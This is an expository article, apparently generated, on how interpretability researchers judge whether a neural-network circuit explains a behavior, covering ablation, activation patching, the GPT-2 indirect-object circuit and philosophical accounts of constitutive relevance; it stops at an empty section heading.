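# Necessity, Sufficiency and Minimality as Criteria for Explaining a Neural Network's Behavior

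## What is a circuit, and when does it count as an explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes down how the trained network arrives at an answer, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They usually propose a circuit, a small part of the network, as the explanation of one particular behavior. To support the proposal, they check whether the circuit is enough to produce the behavior (sufficiency), whether the behavior fails without it (necessity), and whether it contains anything superfluous (minimality).

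These checks can favor different parts of the same network. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. Some of the difficulty is practical, because real networks are messy, but some of it appears even in a network with two components.

### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the higher its probability.

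For each token position the network carries a vector, a long list of numbers, from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer then adds to it in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The equations omit a rescaling step called layer normalization. The attention term is the sum of several attention heads. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term comes from a set of neurons that transforms each position separately. After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

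*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel between components that does no processing of its own. Heads in the same layer operate independently, and each adds its output to the stream. Because the MLP layers also add their outputs, the final stream is the sum of the initial encoding and the output of every head and every MLP layer. A researcher can therefore replace one term in the sum and let the rest of the computation run.

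The sum also means that an early component can act directly on any later one. The network therefore forms a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that takes in its output. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, and any claim about a circuit is relative to that choice. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature studies, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in it. Other researchers use single neurons as components, or treat the same head at two token positions as two components.

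### A behavior is a measurement

According to Conmy and colleagues, circuit researchers first notice a pattern in a model's outputs, collect prompts that elicit it, and choose a metric for its strength. They then search for the components involved. A behavior here is an output pattern measured on a specific set of prompts, and a circuit found for it is not guaranteed to hold on other prompts.

The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference:

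$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of them, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Since a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names.

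The logit difference ignores those other tokens, which is a large part of its appeal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in their practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that a component which raises both names' logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the metric isolates the choice between the names from whether a name comes next at all. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream. A component that adds 2 to one logit always moves the logit difference by 2, whereas the same change can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

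### Circuits and ablation

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network that is responsible for some behavior. The candidate components outside the circuit form its complement. Testing whether a circuit is responsible for the behavior means running the network with some of the network's components switched off.

Switching off a component means overwriting its activation, the output it computes on the current prompt. Researchers call this ablation, and they differ over what to write in. If $a(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$, the three common replacements are:

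| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | the average of $a(x')$ over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample | $a(x')$ for one other prompt $x'$ |

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, state that in all of these methods, the replacement must convey no information about the current prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suggested that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant, which a zero removes. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious completion. This removes the information about which name a head was passing on but keeps the information that it was passing on a name. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, citing the argument that both zeros and averages push the network too far from any state it could actually be in.

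### One patching run, in both directions

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt, and activations can be patched in either direction between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Both have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up.

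1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logits. The model answers "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, say one MLP layer, overwrite its output with the value saved in step 1. Everything downstream then proceeds from the altered stream.
4. Compare the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" across the three runs.

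For the comparison Zhang and Nanda use a normalized score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and +2 after the patch. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, so the score is 0.75. The researcher repeats the run for every component of interest to map the scores across the network.

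Patching activations from the clean run into the corrupted run is called denoising. In noising, we save the activations on the Colosseum prompt, run the Eiffel Tower prompt with the chosen component overwritten by its Colosseum value, and measure how far the logit difference falls from +4 towards −4. If it falls only to +3, noising has removed an eighth of the gap, although denoising the same component restored three quarters of it. The two fractions need not match, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two directions as symmetric. Roughly, denoising tests whether a component is sufficient for the behavior, and noising tests whether it is necessary.

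A patching experiment can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so it misses those that do the same thing on both, however much the answer depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that respond to the language.

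### The three criteria

With ablation in hand, the criteria become measurable. Let $m$ be the average score on the behavior, for instance the mean logit difference. Barez and colleagues give formulas for sufficiency and necessity that amount to these:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{complement ablated})}{m(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{removal effect} = 1 - \frac{m(\text{circuit ablated})}{m(\text{intact})}$$

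Faithfulness, the usual measure of sufficiency, is the share of the behavior that remains when only the circuit works normally. The removal effect, which measures necessity, is the share that disappears when only the circuit is disabled. A circuit is minimal if every component is needed, meaning that removing any one of them would eliminate some of the behavior.

In a small example from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model gives the next word "eat" a probability of 0.98 on the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A search over neurons found a circuit of 11. When every other neuron was set to zero, the circuit scored 0.95 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. When the 11 neurons were set to zero instead, the score was 0.2, and it would have been 0 for a perfect circuit. Both scores are good but not perfect, so someone has to decide how good a circuit's scores must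 be for it to count as an explanation.

Larger circuits make that decision harder. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps a set of named attention heads and replaces the output of all others at the position where the model answers. A set of 79 heads retained about 60% of the model's margin for the right label. An enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so faithfulness can exceed 100%. This can happen when some of the discarded components were lowering the margin.

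Of the three criteria, researchers most often leave minimality untested. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers in this tradition typically claim only to have found a set of components that suffices, not the smallest such set.

The vocabulary is confusing for newcomers, especially "completeness," which has several meanings. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains all the components that the model uses for the task. *Sparse Transformer* uses "completeness" for the score that remains after the circuit is removed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a completeness test as replacing everything outside the explanation, which most authors would call a faithfulness test.

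### Necessary alone or together, on one prompt or on average

A component is individually necessary for a behavior if removing it alone ends the behavior, and a set of components is necessary if removing all of them together does. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts either as necessary if mean ablation brings the model's score for grammatical agreement down to nearly zero. A set can be necessary even if none of its members is, so finding that several components each fail the test alone does not show that the model could do without all of them.

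Another way to test a set of components is to test its complement, the rest of the network. *Query Circuits* (2025) measures the faithfulness of a circuit and of its complement separately. If the complement alone produces almost none of the behavior, the circuit is necessary as a set. For a single component, the complement is nearly the whole network, so it is hard to say what to ablate around a single head. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* avoids faithfulness partly for this reason.

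A claim about a circuit also has to specify which prompts it covers. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single prompt, such as those in *Query Circuits*, from circuits for a task, where researchers average each component's effect over a dataset. Averaging removes the quirks of individual examples, but it can hide how each component's contribution varies between prompts. Suppose a model with two heads is tested on 100 prompts. In one version, the first head produces the entire score on 50 prompts and the second head produces it on the other 50. In another version, each head contributes half of the score on every prompt. Ablating either head halves the average score in both versions, so the average doesn't show whether each prompt depends on one head or both.

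*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on unusual inputs, since dropping them barely changes the average across prompts.

### When either of two components is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical practices, includes a network small enough to check by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal components each copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$. The output is $Y = A \text{ OR } B$, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The behavior to explain is that the network outputs 1 when the input is 1, and ablating a component means setting it to 0.

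$A$ and $B$ can each deliver the 1 without the other, so each is sufficient and neither is individually necessary. The behavior ends only when both are removed.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Removal effect | Anything superfluous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 0 | No |
| $B$ | 1 | 0 | No |
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 1 | Yes, either one |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | No |

No circuit in the table meets all three criteria. The pair is sufficient and necessary but not minimal. A circuit with one component is sufficient and minimal but not necessary, because deleting it from the network doesn't change the behavior. Requiring minimality therefore means leaving out a component that was active and would have produced the behavior by itself.

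Minimality does not determine which of $A$ and $B$ to leave out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no preference that treats $A$ and $B$ alike can select a unique circuit, because exchanging them leaves the network unchanged. In practice, the search procedure breaks the tie. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examines a greedy search, which tests components one after another and discards each one whose replacement leaves the output unchanged. This search discards whichever of $A$ and $B$ it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the published circuit would depend on the order of testing.

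Philosophers call this situation overdetermination, where two or more causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that the interventions interpretability relies on will systematically miss such causes. The structure also occurs outside toy networks. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that start copying the right name to the output when the heads that normally do so are ablated.

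## How were the three criteria first applied to a language model?

Wang and colleagues found these stand-in heads while working out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John at the store. They proposed that the model follows a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Their circuit for this procedure contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They considered only attention heads for the circuit, so the MLP layers ran normally in every test.

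### Seven classes of heads

The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards. They mainly used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one head passes to a chosen destination, such as the logits or a later head, while all other heads keep their original outputs. They took the replacement values from the same three-name sentences they used for ablation. When patching a head's path to the logits changed the logit difference a lot, they looked at where that head attended, then searched for earlier heads that influenced it.

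In the table below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads' output |
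| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

On the example sentence, the duplicate-token and induction heads mark the second "John" as a repetition. At the last token, "to", the S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers, which then give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The negative name movers make "Mary" a less likely prediction. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would limit the penalty in training for a confident mistake.

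Separate evidence supports some of these roles. To check that the name movers copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five most favored tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from sentences where the two names had swapped places, so that the signal pointed to the wrong position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". When they also swapped the identity of the repeated name, it fell to −3.16, close to the normal value with its sign reversed.

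The proposed procedure also implies that mentioning Mary twice should make the model choose the wrong name more often, since the model would discard repeated names. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, counting as an error any case in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

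### How the backup heads came to light

Most classes contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated the three they had found at the same time, the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found that heads that had previously contributed little were now the main source of the right answer. The negative name movers suppressed that answer less, and one of them, 10.7, now promoted it. From the heads with a positive effect, the researchers picked the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

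Of these eight backup name movers, four behave much like the ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

If they had instead ablated one head at a time and kept only those whose removal damaged the behavior, they would have had little reason to include the backup heads, which do almost nothing while the name movers work. They would also have underestimated the name movers, because other heads compensate for their loss. Even ablating all the name movers together makes them look almost unnecessary, although path patching had identified them as the strongest direct contributors to the right answer.

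The MLP layers gave a similar result. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. Someone who tested only one layer at a time would have wrongly concluded that the model could do without the later MLP layers.

### The original formulas

The backup heads led Wang and colleagues to decide that faithfulness could not be the only test of a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every candidate component outside the circuit $C$. The notation $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the components in the set $K$.

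**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to match the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

**Completeness** requires them to keep matching after any part of the circuit is removed from both:

$$\text{for every } K \subseteq C, \quad |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small}$$

**Minimality** requires each component to matter after the removal of some other part of the circuit, which may be empty:

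$$\text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is a } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ such that } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

Faithfulness here is a distance, so the best score is 0, not 1 as in the ratio defined earlier.

The network with two copying components and an OR shows why the last two definitions need $K$. The circuit that contains only $A$ is perfectly faithful. But if $A$ is removed from both the circuit and the network, the circuit is empty and outputs 0, while the network still outputs 1 because of $B$. This difference shows that the circuit left out $B$.

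In the circuit that contains both $A$ and $B$, each looks superfluous when tested alone, but removing both would leave an empty circuit. Under the minimality criterion, $A$ passes because removing it changes the output from 1 to 0 if $K$ contains $B$. $B$ passes in the same way.

The pair therefore meets all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria, although no circuit in this network met the simpler versions. Their definitions avoid the conflict by weakening minimality, so that a component has to matter in some damaged version of the circuit but not necessarily in the intact one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* notes that this is lenient and that its own heads have not been given the conditional test.

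A longer search over $K$ can only make a circuit look worse on completeness, because one bad $K$ is enough to refute it, but can only make the circuit look better on minimality, because one good $K$ is enough to show that a component passes.

### What the circuit scored

The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 away from the model's 3.56, hence the often-repeated figure that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. However, the table of minimality tests in the paper's appendix includes a case where $K$ is empty, and there the intact circuit scores 2.62, which would be 74%.

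The researchers also built a naive circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads, or three of the less clear-cut induction and duplicate-token heads. It had half as many heads as the full circuit, but its score came within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's did. The negative heads are probably part of the reason, since removing both from the full circuit raises its score from 2.62 to 4.07. Researchers judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the naive circuit and missed the backup heads.

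Testing completeness exactly was impractical. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for damaging sets in three ways:

- They chose heads from the circuit at random.
- They removed an entire class, such as all the name movers.
- They built $K$ greedily, repeatedly drawing a random sample of the circuit's remaining heads and adding the one with the largest effect.

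The full circuit did well in the first two searches, where every gap between circuit and model was small. The naive circuit failed both, because the model without $K$ did much better than the circuit without $K$, so including the backup heads helped. In the greedy search, however, both circuits did badly. The full circuit's worst gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

The main text describes the greedy search as maximizing the gap between circuit and model, but the pseudocode in the appendix adds whichever head most changes the circuit's own score and uses the gap only to choose which sets to keep. A search that maximized the gap directly might have found one larger than 3.09. The sets the search found were also hard to interpret. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, which reveals little about what the circuit is missing.

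All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some barely passed. The table shows five of the results, with each change given as a share of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

| Head | Removed first ($K$) | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | The other duplicate-token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 (induction) | The other induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
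| 9.9 (name mover) | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 (name mover) | The other name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 (backup) | All other name movers, backups and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Head 9.0 counts as necessary because it moves the score by 0.04 in a circuit that has already lost most of its ability. Removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers were gone even improved the score, but 9.6 still passes because the formula takes the absolute value of the change. Passing the minimality test therefore shows that a head can influence the behavior, but not that it helps produce it.

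Wang and colleagues acknowledged the mixed outcome, writing that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". Their numbers depend on choices that later researchers made differently, so they are best read as a historical record. For instance, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports near-random accuracy for circuits of this kind when zeros replace the averages. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) still finds the documented circuit incomplete, with a score of 0.300 on its own incompleteness scale, compared with 0.474 for a primary circuit with no backups added.

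### How "completeness" changed its meaning

Some researchers kept the original definition. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applies it to a circuit in Llama-7B that tracks which object is where. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) and *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) both use all three original criteria, but the second paper tests completeness only by removing whole classes of heads. This was one of the two searches that missed the problem in 2022.

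Others replaced the definition with something easier to compute. Yu and colleagues explain that checking every $K$ is intractable and that a random sample of subsets gives an unreliable estimate. They instead test the removal effect, reasoning that the model should perform badly once a complete circuit is removed.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made the same choice. They studied how a small language model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their components were features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a small number of more interpretable parts. To check whether their circuits had missed any of the behavior, they measured the faithfulness of each circuit's complement. Ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance, while getting the same effect with neurons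 required ablating hundreds of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the measure as a formula. With $\overline{C}$ for the complement, $\varnothing$ for the network with every candidate ablated, and $m$ for the average score, it is:

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal value is 0, so a circuit with a higher "completeness" score is less complete. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness for subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues credit the metric to both Marks and Wang, but only Wang's formula ranges over every $K$. They also use "completeness" for an unrelated property of their method for scoring neurons, which is that the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

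Other papers handle the awkward term "completeness" differently. *RelP* (2025) keeps 0 as the ideal score, while *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) subtracts the score from 1 so that higher is better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists the measure as "Necessity (completeness)". *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) defines a circuit as complete if every node in it is necessary, which is closer to minimality. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) drops the word and calls the removal effect "kill".

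A circuit can score perfectly on the newer measure and still fail the original test. For example, suppose a network has three components, $A$, $B$ and $D$, and outputs 1 when at least two of them are working. A circuit made up of $A$ and $B$ produces the output by itself, and $D$ cannot produce it without them, so the circuit has perfect faithfulness and a perfect removal effect. But if $A$ is removed from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has only $B$ left and outputs 0, while the network still has $B$ and $D$ and outputs 1. The original test uses this difference to detect that $D$ is missing from the circuit.

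### Does completeness imply necessity and sufficiency?

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, claim that a complete circuit is automatically both necessary and sufficient. With Wang and colleagues' formula, two choices of $K$ are enough to check this:

$$K = \varnothing: \; |F(C) - F(M)| \qquad\qquad K = C: \; |F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$$

A complete circuit must make both differences small. The first difference measures faithfulness, so a small value makes the circuit sufficient. When the second is small, the model without the circuit does about as well as the model with every candidate component ablated. If that fully ablated model cannot produce the behavior, the circuit's components are necessary as a set.

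The claim is therefore correct for the original definition, with that one proviso. Completeness doesn't make each component individually necessary, since the circuit of $A$ and $B$ in the OR network is complete but still works if either one is removed. The converse is false, because the two-out-of-three network has a circuit that is necessary and sufficient but not complete.

Chang and Bergen's own argument uses a stricter definition of completeness. They call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behavior in some ablated version of the model, and a circuit complete if it contains every relevant parameter. Suppose a model's score is $A + D - E$, where each term is 1 when its component is working. The circuit containing only $A$ passes Wang and colleagues' test, because $D$ and $E$ cancel out and the test never removes one without the other. Under Chang and Bergen's definition the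 circuit is incomplete, since removing either $D$ or $E$ alone would change the score. Their definition implies necessity and sufficiency too, and catches omissions that the 2022 formula misses.

The claim fails if "completeness" means the removal effect. When a network needs both $A$ and $B$ to produce its output, removing $A$ ends the behavior, so $A$ gets a perfect completeness score even though it cannot produce the output alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, which adopts the newer meaning, proves more generally that the smallest circuit with the best possible completeness needs only one input from each such AND gate.

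Chang and Bergen looked for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone, which is known as bigram prediction. In Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion weights, they found a set containing 0.17% of the weights outside the embedding layers. When the rest of those weights were set to zero, the model's token-by-token errors correlated at 0.959 with those of true bigram predictions. Removing the set from the intact model badly damaged its ability to predict text. They call the set necessary and sufficient but don't claim that it is complete, since other, redundant weights might also produce bigram predictions.

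However, the two findings concern different behaviors. The set is sufficient for predicting bigrams, but the removal experiment shows that it is necessary for predicting text in general. If redundant weights could take over the bigram predictions, the set would not be necessary for predicting bigrams.

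## What must a part do to belong to a mechanism?

Philosophers of science debated how to identify the working parts of a brain or a cell before anyone searched a language model for circuits. They call a collection of parts that together produce some phenomenon a mechanism. A part is constitutively relevant if it belongs to the mechanism rather than merely sitting inside the same object. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. A touch-sensitive neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism for backing away, and much of the rest of the worm does not. They add that the worm has mechanisms only for particular things it does. Similarly, a circuit is always a circuit for some behavior.

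### Mutual manipulability

The best-known test comes from Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. To establish that a part is relevant to what a whole does, Craver held, it is enough that:

1. the part lies inside the whole;
2. some change to the part's activity changes the whole's behavior;
3. some change to the whole's behavior changes the part's activity.

Neuroscientists already run experiments of this kind. In bottom-up experiments, they disable ALML and see whether the worm still retreats, or stimulate it with a current and see whether the worm retreats without a touch. In top-down experiments, they touch the worm's head and record from ALML.

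An effect in one direction is not enough to make something part of a mechanism. For example, blood flow in the brain rises when people perform mental tasks, but preventing the rise does not stop them from performing the tasks. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes a passage in which Craver concludes that the change in blood flow is not part of the mechanism.

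That verdict is stronger than Craver's stated rule allows, since a part is irrelevant under the rule only if both directions fail, and here the top-down one succeeds. Baumgartner and Casini take such passages as evidence that Craver needed mutual manipulability to be a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one. Craver and colleagues answer that he offered it only as a sufficient condition, and that a part's status is undetermined when only one direction holds.

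### What happens when there is a backup

Suppose a network has an input $X$, a main component $A$ that copies it, and a backup $B$ that switches on only when $A$ fails:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X \text{ AND NOT } A, \qquad Y = A \text{ OR } B$$

When the input is 1, $A$ is on, $B$ is off and the output $Y$ is 1. The three experiments give these results:

| Experiment | Main component $A$ | Backup $B$ |
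|---|---|---|
| Input on, switch the component off | Output stays on | Output stays on |
| Input off, switch the component on | Output comes on | Output comes on |
| Turn the input on, watch the component | It comes on | It stays off |

$A$ passes the top-down test. Whether it also passes the bottom-up test depends on which experiments count. Craver allows either stimulating or inhibiting a part, so $A$ passes if we may stimulate it while the input is off. But he also limits the changes to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". If we want to know why the network outputs 1 when its input is 1, the input has to stay on. The only available change is then to switch $A$ off, which doesn't change the output. In that case $A$ fails the bottom-up test, as blood flow does, even though $A$ produces the output.

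With the input on, $B$ fails both the top-down and bottom-up tests, so it is irrelevant under Craver's rule. If stimulating $B$ with the input off counts, $B$ passes the bottom-up test and its status is undetermined.

The name movers in GPT-2 small are in much the same position as $A$, since a bottom-up test by removal nearly misses them.

Craver and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using the example of the kidneys, each of which can regulate the concentration of the blood without the other. Normally both work at once, and removing one has no visible effect unless the body is under heavy strain. Baumgartner and Casini reply that a standard causal test handles this case easily, by blocking the route through one kidney and checking whether the input still affects the output through the other. Several theories of causation between events also build on the idea of holding one thing fixed while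 varying another.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

A separate objection to mutual manipulability applies even when nothing is redundant. Craver took his notion of manipulation from the philosopher James Woodward, who requires that an ideal intervention on one thing affect a second only through the first. Without that restriction, an experimenter could not tell whether the first thing or the intervention had produced the effect.

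Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way. A whole cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes. So if an intervention $I$ changes the whole's behavior $\psi$, it also changes the activity $\varphi$ of some part, and there are three ways this could happen:

$$I \to \psi \to \varphi \qquad\qquad I \to \varphi \to \psi \qquad\qquad \psi \leftarrow I \to \varphi$$

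In the two chains, either the whole causes the part or the part causes the whole. Most philosophers of mechanism reject this, because they think causes and effects must be distinct, and a whole is not distinct from the parts it contains. In the remaining structure, $I$ is not an ideal intervention, because it reaches the part by a route that bypasses the whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate this with the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. The movement consists partly of a release of potassium ions in certain cells. A touch causes both, but it does not cause the release by causing the movement.

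If this is right, condition 3 never holds, and if condition 3 is necessary, nothing is ever a relevant part of anything. Treating constitution as a kind of two-way causation would avoid this result, but it creates instantaneous causal loops between wholes and parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead require causes to precede their effects. They argue that when every intervention on the whole also disturbs its parts, the best explanation is that the parts constitute the whole.

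The objection is sound against Craver's wording, but it has little effect on the experiments, because experimenters change the input that triggers a behavior, not the behavior itself. They touch the worm's head to make it retreat. Likewise, circuit researchers change the prompt and see which activations differ.

### Lying between the input and the output

Craver and colleagues answer along these lines, building on Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014). They redescribe the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, so that a top-down experiment intervenes on the input. Four findings are then jointly enough to establish that a part is relevant:

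- With the input on, inhibiting the part alters or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- Turning the input on activates the part in a run where the output occurs.
- The activity in the bottom-up experiments matches the activity in the top-down one, in kind and roughly in size.

The matching condition excludes misleading experiments. Suppose a touch makes a worm's neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving that neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both count as "activating" the neuron, but the experiment shows little about what the neuron does after a touch. Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation for a similar reason.

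This criterion is stricter than the old one, and redundant parts fail it. In the backup network, both $A$ and $B$ fail the inhibition test. This isn't a problem for Craver and colleagues, because they treat the four findings only as evidence of relevance. In their view, a part is relevant because it lies causally between the input and the output. Both kidneys do, even if the body could manage without one of them. Their account of relevance therefore requires neither individual necessity nor minimality, although their evidence includes a test of necessity. In the OR network from the first section, the account would include both components.

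The answer is less clear for an idle backup, and Baumgartner and Casini argue that "causally between" has no single clear meaning. It might mean that the part lies on a causal path, which $B$ does, because if we hold $A$ off, the input switches $B$ on and $B$ switches the output on. It might instead mean that influence actually passes through the part, and none passes through $B$ unless someone disables $A$.

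On this second reading, they show, a part can pass all four tests without transmitting any influence from input to output. Their example has a part $\Phi$, an alternative route $\Omega$ that always follows the input, and three possible background conditions:

| Background | State of $\Phi$ | What the output requires | Test that $\Phi$ passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On regardless of the input | $\Phi$ and $\Omega$ | Inhibition |
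| 2 | Unaffected by the input | $\Phi$ | Stimulation |
| 3 | Follows the input | $\Omega$ only | Top-down activation |

In backgrounds 1 and 2, $\Phi$ affects the output but the input does not affect $\Phi$. In background 3, the input affects $\Phi$ but $\Phi$ does not affect the output. An experimenter who ran each test in a different background would conclude that the input affects the output through $\Phi$, although it does not do so in any background. The same error could occur with a language model if someone ran the noising and denoising experiments on different sets of prompts, so it is worth running every test on the same prompts.

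A looser reading would also include parts that never respond to the input but have to be in place. Craver and colleagues want to count a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the pedal spindle, as part of the mechanism that turns pedaling into motion. Pedaling doesn't change the bracket, so a top-down experiment cannot detect it. Activation patching likewise misses parts that don't change with the input. Baumgartner and Casini object that if such standing conditions count, so do gravity and mild weather. They also object that the new criterion never establishes that a part does not belong, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to draw the boundary of a circuit.

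### Strevens's removal procedure

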